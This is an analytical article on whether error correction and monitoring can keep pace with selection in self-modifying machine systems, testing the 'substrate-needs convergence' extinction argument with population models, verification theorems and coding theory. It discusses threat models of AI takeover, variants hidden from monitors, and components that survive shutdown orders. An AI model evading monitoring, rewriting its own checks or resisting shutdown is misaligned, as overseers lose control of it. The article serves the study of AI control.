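# Whether error correction and monitoring can outpace selection in self-modifying machine systems

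## The claim that correction cannot keep up

A self-modifying machine system is a set of machines and programs that changes its own code, learned parameters or hardware while it runs, including by repairing and replacing its parts. Since 2022 a few writers on AI safety have argued that once such a system can sustain itself without people, it will eventually become lethal to them, whatever its makers intended. They say that harmful changes will arise in its parts faster than any process can find and undo them, and that changes that help a part last or multiply will accumulate until they determine what the whole system does. Critics answer that engineers already run very complicated systems with very few failures, and that a more intelligent controller should do even better.

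A warehouse can illustrate the terms that recur throughout the dispute. It is a self-modifying machine system because its robots retrain every night on the day's mistakes and build one another's spare parts. A *variant* is any changed version of a component, whether the change came from damage, learning, redesign or a new connection between parts. For example, a robot is a variant if last night's training slightly changed its gripping routine. *Selection* is the process by which variants become more common because their effects help them persist or multiply, whether or not anyone intends it. If the warehouse copies the software of its fastest robot to all the others, a routine that skips a slow safety check will spread, although nobody decided to drop the check.

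*Error correction* means comparing a state with a standard and restoring it when it differs, as when a central computer overwrites any robot program that doesn't match the approved one. *Monitoring* means observing a system's parts or effects in order to detect what needs correcting. A camera that counts near-collisions is a monitor. (There is an awkwardness here already: the overwriting would also erase whatever the robots had usefully learned overnight.)

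### Where the claim comes from

The argument comes from Forrest Landry, a philosopher who writes in a dense analytical notation of his own. Much of what AI safety forums have discussed is other people's summaries of it. Remmelt Ellen, who posts as "Remmelt", has been writing these summaries since 2022. In the comments under one of them, *The Control Problem* (2023), Ellen credits Landry with all of the technical argument. Landry gave a spoken account in March 2023, transcribed in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 181*. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* (2024), by Will Petillo, condenses the argument to nine steps. Ellen checked that version for accuracy, and Petillo took no position on whether the argument is true.

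The argument is called *substrate-needs convergence*, a substrate being the physical material of a thing. Ellen explains it most plainly in *The convergent dynamic we missed*. Every physical part wears out, so machinery that sustains itself has to make its own spares, which means running the mines, chemical plants and chip factories too. If the parts vary, some will happen to have side effects that lead to more parts like them being made, and those parts will become more common. This can happen without the parts having goals or any planner noticing. Over many rounds, the machinery reshapes its surroundings to suit machinery. Hardware tolerates a far wider range of temperatures and pressures than a human body does, and making it requires heat and chemicals that kill people, so the surroundings gradually become unlivable for humans.

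Ellen presents substrate-needs convergence as the complement of instrumental convergence, the idea in AI safety that a planner with almost any goal will seek resources and survival because they help it achieve that goal. Instrumental convergence comes from optimisation inside the machine for goals it represents, while substrate-needs convergence comes from outside selection on the machine's parts, for needs that nothing in the machine represents.

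The thesis applies only to a specific kind of AI, which *Limits to Control* (Ellen, 2025) defines as an assembly of artificial components that keeps learning new functions and maintains itself without humans or other organic life. No current AI system fits this definition, because people still supply the chips, power and repairs. "Safety" means only that the conditions the machinery causes stay within the range humans need to survive. "Long term" means forever in theory and hundreds of years in practice.

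### Nine steps, of which one does the work

In paraphrase, Petillo's post runs as follows.

1. No system can completely sense, model, simulate, evaluate and act on its wider environment.
2. Machinery that modifies itself will therefore have effects that it cannot foresee.
3. Among those effects, some newly learned or assembled subsystems will act to grow more than the system intended.
4. Selection favours the subsystems that grow over those that serve the original goals.
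5. Preserving the goal-serving subsystems against selection takes more control than any system of any type can have.
6. Subsystems that are efficient at meeting their own needs gradually replace the rest.
7. The physical needs of silicon machines and carbon-based life are incompatible.
8. Self-sustaining machines have a competitive advantage over life.
9. So the system eventually expands and destroys biological life as a side effect, whatever values it started with.

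The later steps can be disputed. A critic under *The Control Problem* asked where the logical necessity was, given that the machines have the rest of the solar system to work with. But those steps matter only if step five holds. Steps one to four are fairly modest, since every large engineered system has effects that its designers failed to foresee, and some of its parts do drift. Step five claims that nothing can catch the drift in time. In the discussion under Petillo's post, supporters and sceptics both called this claim the main crux, and a reply defending the post conceded that the conclusion fails without it.

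Petillo describes the gap between the control needed and the control possible as a difference in kind. If that is right, more computing power or a cleverer controller would not close it. The support Petillo offers is an illustration. The pressure of a gas is easy to predict because the motions of its molecules average out. The paths of three bodies orbiting one another are hard to predict for long because the system is chaotic, so small measurement errors grow. How much an AI can control depends on which of the two the world resembles. This is a reasonable way to frame the question but does not answer it, and Petillo says that proving the step is beyond the scope of the post.

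Sceptics in the thread disagreed. One pointed out that small errors need not compound, because people keep failure rates low by working below a system's limits and adding backups, and building such protections takes intelligence. Another said that a superintelligence that lost control of itself this way must have devoted too little of its processing to monitoring, which would be oddly incompetent. Petillo replied that the task is impossible in principle, so no better allocation of resources would help. This reply restates step five without adding support for it.

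In a better reply, the defenders granted that error correction works with high confidence on bits and that backups work well in aircraft, where the code isn't constantly changing, but asked how useful a backup is when the running code keeps changing as the system learns. The answer depends on the kind of fault. A *storage error* is a departure from what someone stored or specified, such as a flipped bit, and a stored original can be used to identify and correct it. A *functional error* is unwanted behaviour from code that the machine stores and executes exactly as specified. When the warehouse routine skips the safety check, that is a functional error, even though every copy of the routine may be bit-for-bit perfect.

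Another defender cited Boeing, where a door came off an aircraft in flight despite engineering controls, a regulator and the recent loss of two aircraft. The example shows that control procedures sometimes fail, which nobody in the thread had denied. Step five depends on the much stronger claim that failures accumulate beyond anyone's power to repair.

One commenter argued that if people can work out that a well-intentioned superintelligence will drift into killing them, the superintelligence can work it out too, and would shut itself down. Petillo answered that by then it may be too late. In a system already spread across the world, a shutdown order removes the components that obey it and leaves the ones that are hard to switch off, which adds another selective pressure in the wrong direction. Petillo saw much less of an obstacle to shutting down a system still contained in a laboratory.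 Defenders of the thesis also accept that engineers might build machinery that starts out directed at goals people have chosen, but they doubt that it would stay that way.

According to one defence of the claim, a sceptic would have to show either that nothing in the system selects errors in the direction of harm to people, or that some built-in method detects and corrects those errors comprehensively enough and fast enough to prevent the harm.

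### Five stages of control

Step five relies on Ellen's account of control in *The Control Problem*, which describes control as a loop of five stages and alleges a limit at each.

| Stage | What the controller does | The alleged limit |
|---|---|---|
| Sense | Takes in signals from the environment and from its own hardware | Sensors are local and noisy, compression loses information, and differences too small to measure can grow large |
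| Model | Builds a representation of the environment | The interactions of machinery with society and nature may be more complex than anything the machinery can represent, and the code it will learn depends on inputs it has not yet received |
| Simulate | Works out how effects will spread | There may be no shortcut for predicting what future code will do, short of running it |
| Compare | Measures the predicted effects against reference values | Effects of many kinds need a common scale, and somebody has to make contestable value judgements to set the standard |
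| Correct | Acts on the world to change the outcome | Correction lags behind measurement, actuators reach only nearby effects, and each correction feeds back into what the sensors pick up next |

Ellen presents most of these limits as questions for academics to answer. Landry went further on the podcast, claiming that there are insurmountable barriers at all five stages, for several independent reasons, and that failure at any one stage would be enough to defeat the effort to make AI safe. The example discussed most was Rice's theorem, a result in computer science. Under this theorem, no single procedure can examine every possible program and decide correctly whether it has a given behavioural property, such as being safe.

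These are mostly limits on completeness. No controller can know all of its inputs or predict every output of every program, but that doesn't mean it must miss the things that matter. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent engineers from writing programs of a restricted kind that a checker can handle, and a thermostat can hold a room at 20 degrees with almost no information about the air in it.

Ellen (2025) argues in *Some mistakes in thinking about AGI evolution and control* that a control algorithm runs only in the machine's digital processing, while selection runs through every physical interaction between the components and the world, including those the controller never detects. Selection can therefore outpace correction there, even if it is the "dumber" process. Ellen concludes that the control loop would have to contain the whole evolutionary loop.

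If the danger to people is that their surroundings become unliveable, a controller could monitor the surroundings and leave most of the causes alone. Ellen anticipates this objection, and replies that temperature and pressure are easy to measure and control, but that the machinery would need, and selection would favour, innumerable subtler conditions that no built-in method could track. The remaining disagreement is whether a change large enough to kill people could build up through conditions that nobody measures, and not show in the ones people do measure until it is too late to reverse. Ellen asserts that it could, but neither the summaries nor the podcast works through a case.

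### No guarantee, likely failure, certain failure

There are three versions of the claim that correction cannot keep up, and they need very different amounts of evidence. People on both sides tend to discuss them as if they were one.

The mildest version of the claim is that no guarantee is possible, though failure might still be rare. In *The Control Problem*, Ellen calls this uncontainability, meaning that no method can establish a sound statistical guarantee that the chance of a self-sufficient AI wiping out humanity stays below some acceptable level.

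Petillo argues only that failure is plausible, and mostly sets aside the stronger claim that it is likely. The immune system suppresses most of the cells in a body that turn cancerous, but a few get through. A superintelligence might do better than an immune system because it is clever, or worse because it is vast and complicated. Petillo treats this as a question of likelihood and therefore outside the scope of the post.

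The strongest version of the claim is that failure is certain, given time. Ellen writes that the chance of a human-lethal outcome converges toward certainty and that the trend cannot be otherwise. Petillo's introduction to a series of posts on the subject, *Substrate Needs Convergence*, states that it is impossible in principle to build a self-sufficient machine ecosystem compatible with biological life. *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, Roman Yen's lay summary of a Landry dialogue, likewise calls long-term alignment by external means strictly impossible.

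Nearly all of the supporting material (noise, Rice's theorem, the limits of modelling) bears on the claim that no guarantee is possible. To conclude that failure is certain, the argument also needs a premise about rates: that the chance of an irreversible failure in each period doesn't shrink toward zero fast enough for the system to escape failure. One commenter suspected that the proofs relied on infinite time, in which anything possible eventually happens, but Petillo denied it. The argument then needs an actual rate, and the one offered is Landry's estimate, reported by Ellen, that selection among machine components would take less than 500 years to cause extinction across the whole ecosystem. Ellen gives several reasons for expecting it to be quick. Machine evolution could reuse ready-made functions, code copies easily between standardised parts, factories produce hardware in days to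 months, and current conditions on Earth are far from what machinery needs. These are reasons to expect machine evolution to be faster than biological evolution, but they don't yield a figure of 500 years or any other.

Ellen argues that the mildest claim is enough for policy, because nobody should build something that could end humanity without a guarantee that it won't. This position concerns how much risk to accept, and a reader can hold it without believing anything about selection.

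### What its proponents have published

Ellen's own project notice, *Formalize the Hashiness Model of AGI Uncontainability*, acknowledges that nobody had constructed a theorem in mathematical notation that proves uncontainability from empirically sound premises. Landry had formalised the reasoning in a mix of computer programs and analytical language that other researchers could not use. The plan was to fix this with Anders Sandberg, a researcher known for work at Oxford on the long-term future. He and Landry had already arrived at a simple model over five conversations.

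The model's name comes from hash functions, which scramble their input so thoroughly that changing one bit changes the output beyond recognition. Sandberg proposed representing the AI and the system that aligns it as mathematical functions, then varying how complex the functions are and how "hashy", meaning how much they mix information. One could then ask when the aligning system can still find tests that keep the AI's output within bounds. This would at least provide a scale for step five, which compares two amounts of control for which the summaries give no unit. However, the planned theorem covered only uncontainability, and convergence on extinction was to be handled later as separate work.

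According to the notice, a draft paper was due by April. When a reader of Petillo's 2024 post asked for a link to the proof of step five, the reader was asked to be patient and told that people had to understand the shape of the argument before its formal version would mean anything to them. This answer gives an outsider nothing to check, though it may well be true of unfamiliar mathematics. In June 2025 the group held a three-day meeting at the University of Louisville. The programme, *Limits to Control Workshop*, listed a paper on control limits by Sandberg, Aybars Kocoglu and Thibaud Veron as forthcoming, and a talk by Sandberg on theoretical limits titled "Do any of them actually tell us anything?" A month later Ellen still counted impossibility theorems among the things the field aims to discover.

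As of December 2026, neither the paper nor any other proof of step five appears to have been published. In November, the workshop's page still had a placeholder where the results were meant to go. The closest support in a journal is by Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who also took part in the workshop. Yampolskiy argued in 2022 that people cannot fully control advanced AI, which supports the claim that no guarantee is possible but not the claim about selection.

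## What it would mean for correction to win the race

Whether correction can outpace selection depends on rates, but step five of Petillo's summary includes none. One workable way to measure the race is to count copies of harmful variants. Correction wins if the count stays low indefinitely, and loses if it grows without limit. The outcome then depends on how fast the copies multiply, how fast the system removes them and how long it takes to notice them. A single failure can also be irreversible, so it matters whether the chance of such a failure falls as the system keeps changing.

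### What selection needs

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin gave the standard conditions for natural selection. Individuals in a population must differ, the differences must affect how well they survive or reproduce, and offspring must tend to resemble their parents in those respects. The warehouse from the previous section meets all three conditions. Its robots differ after a night's training, the central computer copies the fastest one, and the copies behave like the original. If the computer picked a robot to copy at random, routines would still spread or vanish by chance, but nothing would favour the routine that skips the safety check.

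Selection may even work on a single thing that never reproduces, as Arthur (2026) argues in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*. The thing's features must vary at random, some of its states must last longer than others, and the variation must be slow enough that earlier gains aren't constantly lost. Arthur illustrates this with a single combination lock that has 23 letter wheels. Spinning all the wheels once a second would take about 10²⁵ years to hit a given phrase. If each wheel stays put once it shows the right letter, it takes about ten minutes.

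Arthur counts neural network training as an example of selection, because the network's parameters change in small steps that depend on randomly chosen data, and settings that produce low error tend to persist. The example fits only loosely, since the training algorithm calculates the direction of each step instead of trying changes blindly. The settings that persist are also the ones that score well in training, which may have nothing to do with what the hardware needs. A machine can therefore be subject to selection without approaching the outcome that substrate-needs convergence predicts, and it would take a separate argument to show that the variants that last are also the lethal ones.

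Arthur also excludes repeated sorting without new variation from cumulative selection. When gravel falls through a stack of ever finer meshes, only the smallest stones reach the bottom, but no new variation has arisen, so nothing has built up. Petillo remarks that a shutdown order leaves behind the components that are hard to switch off. A single order sorts components as the meshes sort gravel, and it becomes a step in cumulative selection only if the survivors keep changing and face further attempts to switch them off.

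### Taking one condition away

In a forum discussion of substrate-needs convergence, a commenter who posts as chasmani argued that if selection needs all of its conditions, an engineer has to remove only one. Selection requires variation, and error-correcting codes can make copying errors arbitrarily rare over a finite period. It also requires a population competing for resources, which a single AI would not have. Even if some variation remained, the system might be in a safe configuration, with dangerous ones too different to reach by chance through small changes. Faster processes might also overwhelm selection, or work against it as an immune system does.

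One participant agreed that low error rates would settle the matter but asked what counts as an error. Variation can come from hardware faults, but also from randomness in a system's interactions with its environment. Small changes are not necessarily safe, because a slight change in an intelligent system's goals can produce a large change in its behavior. The participant had once shared the view that a single AI escapes selection, but had come to doubt it because anything clever enough to count as a general intelligence probably has semi-independent internal parts that can compete with one another.

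Ellen made the same two points. First, perfect storage doesn't remove variation, because learning changes a system's code and the system can copy that change like any other code. Second, selection acts on components. For example, stretches of DNA that copy themselves around a genome are under selection inside one body, although nobody would call them agents.

These replies are right that having only one AI doesn't remove competition, and that a system that learns has variation by design, but they leave open how strong the selection is. Ellen asked whether any other process could drown out *all* selection over some number of reproduction cycles, which is more than correction has to do. A warehouse can tolerate some selection for faster gripping, as long as harmful routines don't multiply faster than it removes them.

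By the end of the exchange, chasmani had settled on a supervising AI that stops the other parts from undergoing selection. Somebody would have to build it on purpose, since selection would not produce one that protects people. Unless the supervisor understands the system well enough to stop self-copying parts from getting started, it would also have to defeat them every time, because such a part needs to win only once.

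### Copying against removal

To quantify this with a small model, suppose harmful variants arise at an average rate of *u* per day, each existing copy produces another at rate *r*, and the system removes each copy at rate *d*. The events are random, and one copy's fate doesn't affect another's. Mathematicians call this a birth-death-immigration process, where the newly arisen variants are the immigrants.

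The average number of copies, *m*, changes by *u* + (*r* − *d*)*m* per day. When *d* exceeds *r*, every lineage (a variant and all the copies descended from it) eventually dies out, but new lineages keep arriving, so the average settles at *u*/(*d* − *r*).

When *r* exceeds *d*, some lineages last for ever. Let *q* be the chance that a lineage starting from one copy dies out. The next thing to happen to that copy is removal, with probability *d*/(*r* + *d*), or copying, with probability *r*/(*r* + *d*). After copying there are two copies, and both of their lines must die out, which has probability *q*². So

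*q* = *d*/(*r* + *d*) + *q*² × *r*/(*r* + *d*).

This has the solutions *q* = 1 and *q* = *d*/*r*, and the smaller one applies. A new lineage therefore survives with probability 1 − *d*/*r*.

Now let one harmful variant arise every two days (*u* = 0.5) and let each copy make one more per day (*r* = 1).

| Removal rate *d*, per day | Long-run result |
|---|---|
| 2 | Every lineage dies out, and half a copy exists on average |
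| 1.25 | Every lineage dies out, and two copies exist on average |
| 1.01 | Every lineage dies out, and 50 copies exist on average |
| 0.9 | One new lineage in ten survives, so a lasting one starts every 20 days |

According to *Population Processes with Immigration* (2018), such a population settles into a steady distribution if copying is slower than removal and grows exponentially if copying is faster. *On a flexible construction of a negative binomial model* (2018) gives the form of the steady distribution, which is very uneven. At *d* = 1.25 the average is two copies, but there are none about 45% of the time and ten or more about 4% of the time.

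In this model, whether the number of harmful variants runs away depends only on *r* and *d*. Proponents often say that harmful changes will *arise* faster than anything can correct them, but a higher rate of arising only raises the average. If variants arise ten times as often, the average at *d* = 1.25 goes from two copies to 20 and stays there. Monitoring could also, in principle, show that runaway growth is getting close, because the standing number climbs steeply as the margin shrinks.

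Correction needs spare capacity as well as speed. The model favors correction by assuming that removal can keep pace with any number of copies. Suppose instead that the system can remove at most ten copies a day. Once there are ten copies, they produce ten more per day and an average of half a copy arises independently, so removal falls behind for good unless the number happens to drop by chance. Bursts of that size are not rare at *d* = 1.25, so this system would lose before long, even though *d* exceeds *r* on an ordinary day.

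Variants that never copy themselves are a milder problem. With *r* = 0, the average is *u*/*d*. If nothing removes a kind of variant, it accumulates at a constant rate of half a copy a day, or about 180 a year. This is selection by persistence, as in Arthur's lock, and it leaves much more time to respond than exponential growth does.

### A class that monitoring cannot see

So far every harmful variant has been equally easy to find. If one new variant in a hundred instead belongs to a class that monitoring misses completely, only routine replacement of old parts removes the variants in that class. It does so at 0.2 per day, while they copy themselves once a day like the others.

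The visible variants stay at about two copies. Hidden ones arise once every 200 days, and four in five of their lineages survive, so a lasting one starts every 250 days on average. It then grows at 0.8 per day and typically reaches a million copies in under three weeks. An operator who watched only the visible count would see no change. Removing the visible variants ten times faster would nearly eliminate them but would not delay the hidden lineage.

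The mean removal rate across all new variants is misleading here. It is about 1.24 per day, well above the copying rate, yet the system still loses. In the long run, the outcome depends on the class of variants whose copying rate most exceeds its removal rate, however rarely its members arise.

This is the best case that the model offers for step five, but it depends on what is in the blind spot. If the hidden variants copied themselves only once every ten days, routine replacement would make every lineage die out, even without monitoring. A variant that is invisible as a single copy may also become obvious once there are ten thousand. The warehouse camera can't read a gripping routine, but it counts near-collisions. If the effects show up while the damage is still reversible, the hidden class is just one that the system detects late. Ellen's long-run prediction requires a class that multiplies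 faster than routine replacement removes it and stays hidden until it has done something irreversible.

### What a delay costs

Detection may come too late because, as Ellen points out, inspecting a new piece of code takes many times longer than running it. By the time a checker has measured an effect and compared it with a standard, the effect may have fed back on itself and moved beyond what the checker can measure.

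With unchecked growth at rate *g*, one copy becomes *e*^(*gt*) copies on average after time *t*. At a rate of 1 per hour, a ten-hour delay allows about 22,000 copies, while a five-hour delay allows about 150. The number of copies depends only on the product of growth rate and delay, so a ten-hour delay is harmless if the variant is a type of hardware whose numbers double once a month, because they would grow by only about 1% in that time.

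Whether 22,000 copies are too many depends on how removal works. In some systems, finding one bad copy identifies all of them. The warehouse's central computer, for example, can recognise a faulty program and overwrite it on every robot at once. Removing 22,000 copies is then about as easy as removing one, and what matters is the harm they did in ten hours. In other systems, the checker has to find each copy separately, ten hours after that copy appears. Each copy then makes ten more on average before it is removed, and the lineage is almost certain to survive. The lineage is sure to die out only if the average copy makes no more than one other, which here requires a delay of an hour or less.

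Ellen considers and rejects a version of the proposal to hold each new variant back until somebody has checked it, which would make the system somewhat less adaptable. The system can't pause everything, because the checker is part of it. If it pauses only the changed code, something must confirm that the supposedly unchanged code is unchanged. And the checker can't work out the full effects of a paused variant without running it and letting it interact with everything it will later encounter.

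The last objection is the most serious, because a trial in isolation can miss effects that appear only in use. Testing can still help, since a staged release exposes a variant to real conditions in one aisle of the warehouse before it reaches the rest. Ellen shows that the delay can't be zero but doesn't give a growth rate for harmful effects. Without that rate, nobody can tell whether a realistic delay allows 22,000 copies or a 1% increase.

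### Small chances over many modifications

Suppose the system keeps the number of harmful copies low, but each modification carries a one-in-a-million chance of a failure that nobody can undo. The chance of getting through *n* modifications without such a failure is (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ, which is about 37% for a million modifications and 0.005% for ten million. With any constant chance of failure per modification, however small, this figure approaches zero as modifications accumulate. To get through a billion modifications with a total failure chance of 1%, the system would need a failure chance per modification of about one in 100 billion.

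A system can modify itself indefinitely and still have a chance of never failing, if the chance of failure at each modification falls fast enough. If the first modification has a 1% chance of failure, the next 0.1%, the next 0.01% and so on, the chance of ever failing is about 1.1%. In general, let *p*ₙ be the chance of failure at the *n*th modification, given that all earlier ones succeeded. The chance of never failing is the product of all the terms (1 − *p*ₙ). If no single modification is certain to fail, this product is above zero exactly when the sequence of *p*ₙ is summable, meaning that its sum is finite.

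To keep eventual failure from being certain, *p*ₙ must fall toward zero fast enough that its sum is finite. If *p*ₙ is 0.01/*n*², the sum is finite and the lifetime risk is about 1.6%. If *p*ₙ is 0.01/*n*, the sum is infinite and failure is eventually certain, but the risk is still only 19% after a billion modifications and takes nearly 10³⁰ to reach 50%. We could therefore infer little about the next few centuries from a proof that failure is certain in the limit, unless the proof also gave a rate.

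Why would the chance fall at all? A participant in another forum discussion doubted that it would, since independent risks have no reason to shrink on their own. One answer is that the risks may not be independent. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the design has a flaw that causes failure in 1% of modifications, and otherwise it is sound. The risk starts at 0.1% per modification and drops to about 0.04% after a hundred clean ones, because a clean record is evidence against the flaw. The total never exceeds 10%. (This assumes that a perfectly sound design is possible, which is exactly what the two sides disagree about.)

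The chance can also fall because the system makes its tests stricter. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a statistical test and gives the machine a lifetime error budget. With a budget of 5%, the *k*th test may wrongly approve a change with probability at most 0.05/(*k*(*k* + 1)). That is 2.5% for the first test and 0.045% for the tenth, and the terms add up to 5%. So the chance of *ever* adopting a change that isn't an improvement stays below 5%, however long the machine runs. Wu and colleagues note that this refutes the idea that any nonzero error rate per attempt must end in failure.

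Stricter tests need more trials, but the increase is modest. By their formula, about 9,500 paired trials are enough for the first test to detect a five-point improvement nine times out of ten, and about 40,000 are enough for the millionth. When the number of trials can't grow, stricter tests miss more real improvements. In one simulated setting with at most 512 trials per test, the chance of detecting a real improvement fell from 29% at an error level of 5% to under 5% at the level allowed for the tenth test.

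In 2,000 simulated runs of 40 rounds each, a program adjusted the settings of a numerical method. With only a quick screening test, 76.5% of the runs adopted at least one change that wasn't an improvement. With the error budget, none did, but this took about nine times as many evaluations. A constant 5% test on every change also produced no errors, so the experiment doesn't show that the falling schedule made the difference. The guarantee covers only a score declared in advance, so a change that raises the score but harms people would pass. It also requires that the machine cannot rewrite the part that does the testing.

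A system can eliminate risk by rejecting every change, so the harder task is to keep the total risk finite while still improving. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, proves that a common kind of check, the classifier, can't do both under most schedules for reducing false approvals. A classifier labels each proposed change safe or unsafe based on some of its features. If safe and unsafe changes overlap in those features, a classifier that lets through fewer bad changes must also let through fewer good ones. When the false approval rate for the *n*th change falls like 1/*n*² or any similar power, the expected total number of good changes approved is finite, so the system effectively stops improving.

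Scrivens also gives figures for a finite run of a million proposals, where the false-approval rates add up to one and the features of safe and unsafe changes differ by one standard deviation. Even if every proposal is good, the best possible classifier can be expected to approve about 87 improvements. A check that accepts only changes it can prove safe, and recognises half of the good ones, would approve about 500,000.

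The theorem does not rule out the proof-based check, because the check never approves an unsafe change. In the simplest design, engineers start from settings they know to be safe and calculate how far the settings can move before the behaviour could become unsafe. The check then accepts anything within that distance. This satisfies Scrivens's definition of unlimited improvement, which requires only that the system accept good changes without end. But every accepted setting stays close to the starting point, so the system needs new proofs as it moves further away. The theorem also does not rule out a few slowly falling schedules, although Scrivens shows that classifiers remain far behind under those as well.

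So continued change with a finite total risk is mathematically possible, and the dispute is over whether real checks can keep improving as the machine grows more complicated. Sandberg's outline in *Formalize the Hashiness Model of AGI Uncontainability* suggests that they can't, because the resources needed for control become unattainable as the machine's behaviour becomes more complex. If that is true, *p*ₙ would stop falling or start to rise. The claim could settle the question if proven, but it is still a conjecture.

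### Eigen's error threshold

In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen asked how long a self-copying molecule could be before copying errors destroyed the information it carried. This led to a famous result in biology about errors that overwhelm selection, usually called the "error catastrophe". It does not prove that harmful variants must take over, though the name makes it sound that way.

Suppose the best sequence has *L* symbols and each symbol has a chance *μ* of being wrong in a copy. A fraction *Q* = (1 − *μ*)^*L* of its copies are then perfect. If it copies itself *σ* times as fast as its mutants, it can persist only while *σQ* is greater than 1, so *L* must be less than roughly ln(*σ*)/*μ*. With one error per thousand symbols and a twofold copying advantage, the limit is about 690 symbols. Above that limit, selection can no longer maintain the best sequence, and the population spreads across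 the possible sequences.

The threshold is not a universal law, even for living things. It is sharp because Eigen's model assumes that one sequence is good and all the others are equally bad, as Altenberg (2019) points out in *How Much Information Can Natural Selection Maintain?* If each symbol instead makes its own small contribution to fitness, information declines gradually as the error rate rises, and there is no maximum sequence length.

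Copying errors also limit the spread of harmful variants as much as useful ones. A harmful routine that copies itself at rate *r* passes on its harmful trait at a rate of only *rQ*, where *Q* is now the fraction of copies that keep the trait. In the losing case above, with *r* = 1 and *d* = 0.9, the routine would stop spreading if more than a tenth of its copies lost the trait. Copying that inaccurate would protect the warehouse from the harmful routine, but it would also ruin the useful ones.

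Machines can copy far more accurately. With one error per trillion symbols, the same twofold advantage would preserve a sequence of nearly 700 billion symbols. Digital systems can stay far below Eigen's threshold and still lose the race, because a functional error can spread without any copying mistakes. Correcting storage errors keeps *Q* close to 1, which preserves a harmful routine the system has already accepted as faithfully as a good one.

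## What codes and redundant copies can guarantee

Engineers can make storage errors as rare as they like by adding redundancy, and the amount they need grows slowly as the target error rate falls. The mathematics is sound, but it assumes that errors in different copies are independent, and in practice they often aren't.

### Two ways to repair a bit

The simplest code stores every bit three times. Suppose the warehouse's central computer stores a 1 as 111, and a stray particle flips the middle copy to leave 101. The computer takes a majority vote, reads a 1 and restores the copies to 111. The vote fails only if at least two copies flip before the next repair. If each copy flips with probability *p* in that time, independently of the others, the chance of failure is 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³, or roughly 3*p*². At *p* = 0.001 that is about 3 in a million. With five copies, at least three have to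 flip, and the chance drops to about 1 in 100 million.

Repetition uses a lot of storage. A parity check adds only one bit to a group, chosen so that the total number of 1s is even. If a bit flips, the count becomes odd, which shows that there is an error but not where it is. In 1950 the mathematician Richard Hamming published a code that locates the error by using overlapping groups. It stores four bits of data in seven positions, with check bits in positions 1, 2 and 4.

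| Check | Positions it covers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 5, 7 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 6, 7 |
| 4 | 4, 5, 6, 7 |

To store 1011, the computer puts those bits in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7, then sets the check bits so that every group has an even number of 1s. The result is 0110011. If position 6 flips, the computer reads 0110001. Check 1 is still even, but checks 2 and 4 are odd. Since 2 + 4 = 6, the error is in position 6, and the computer flips it back. This works for any single error, because each number from 1 to 7 is the sum of a different combination of 1, 2 and 4.

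Hamming's code uses seven bits to store four data bits, where triple repetition uses twelve, and it is nearly as reliable. At *p* = 0.001, a block fails about 21 times in a million, against 12 in a million for four triplicated bits. But if two bits in a block flip, the code corrects the wrong bit. For example, if positions 6 and 7 both flip, only check 1 fails, so the computer flips position 1 and adds a third error. Error-correcting memory in servers typically uses a larger version of the code with one more check, which detects double errors but can't repair them.

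### Shannon's theorem

With repetition, driving the failure rate toward zero takes more and more copies of every bit. Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Labs, proved in 1948 that other codes can avoid this growth. Every noisy channel (a storage device counts as one) has a capacity *C*, measured in bits of data per bit stored. For any rate below *C* and any target failure probability above zero, some code with long enough blocks meets the target. Above *C*, no code can make failure arbitrarily rare.

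When each bit flips independently with probability *p*, the capacity is

*C* = 1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

At *p* = 0.001, *C* is about 0.989, so roughly 1.2% extra storage is enough, in principle, for any level of reliability short of perfection. If one bit in ten flips, *C* is 0.53, and just under double the storage is enough.

The theorem assumes that the noise has steady statistics and, in this version, that each flip is independent of the others. It also assumes that the encoder and decoder work perfectly, and the blocks may have to be very long. Shannon proved that good codes exist without saying how to build them, although codes in use today come close to the limit.

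### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

The parts of a real decoder can also fail. The mathematician John von Neumann addressed this problem in lectures given in 1952 and published in 1956. He proposed replacing each wire in a computer with a bundle of wires meant to carry the same bit, and each logic gate with a matching set of gates. Some wires in each bundle will carry the wrong value, and without correction, their share grows at every step of the computation.

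Von Neumann therefore added a restoring stage after each step. In one version, every gate in the stage picks three wires from the bundle at random and outputs the majority value. Let *x* be the fraction of wires that are wrong on entering, and let each gate give the opposite of its correct output with probability *ε*. The fraction that are wrong on leaving is then about

*ε* + (1 − 2*ε*)(3*x*² − 2*x*³).

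Suppose *ε* is 1% and a tenth of the wires are wrong. One stage reduces the fraction of wrong wires to 3.7%, a second reduces it to 1.4%, and further stages bring it to just above 1%. It can't fall below the gates' own error rate, but a bundle that is 99% right still carries its bit unambiguously. If *ε* is 20%, the same stage increases the fraction of wrong wires from 10% to 22%, then to 27%, and eventually to half, at which point the bundle carries no information.

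The threshold for this stage is *ε* = 1/6. Von Neumann's full construction used a different type of gate and needed a failure rate below about 1%. Wider bundles help only below the threshold, where they can make the machine as reliable as its owner wants, apart from the final step of reading the answer off the bundle. Von Neumann's threshold is a real example of the difference in kind that Petillo alleges for control, but anyone can calculate which side of it a machine is on, and working computer chips have failure rates many orders of magnitude below it.

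The extra hardware needed is modest because the chance that most of a bundle goes wrong falls exponentially with its width. A computation with *w* operations has *w* chances to fail, so the width has to grow only in proportion to log *w*. The total hardware is then of order *w* log *w*, the figure that the computer scientist Nicholas Pippenger gave in a 1990 account of work that built on von Neumann's. Going from a million operations to a trillion doubles the hardware per operation.

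If storage errors are independent, a machine can also run for ever with a finite total risk of failure. If the width of the bundles keeps growing with the logarithm of the number of operations so far, the chance of failure at the *n*th operation can fall like 1/*n*², and those chances have a finite sum. A machine that kept adding hardware at this slow pace could compute indefinitely and probably never suffer an uncorrected storage error.

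### A petabyte for a billion years

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman use these results to argue that advanced AI would let an institution pursue a fixed set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Part of their argument is that the goals can survive that long as information. The institution could store them in great detail, even as an entire artificial mind to consult in new situations. Codes would correct small hardware errors. Copies in distant places would protect against fires and earthquakes, which are easy to notice, so the institution could replace a lost copy before it lost the others.

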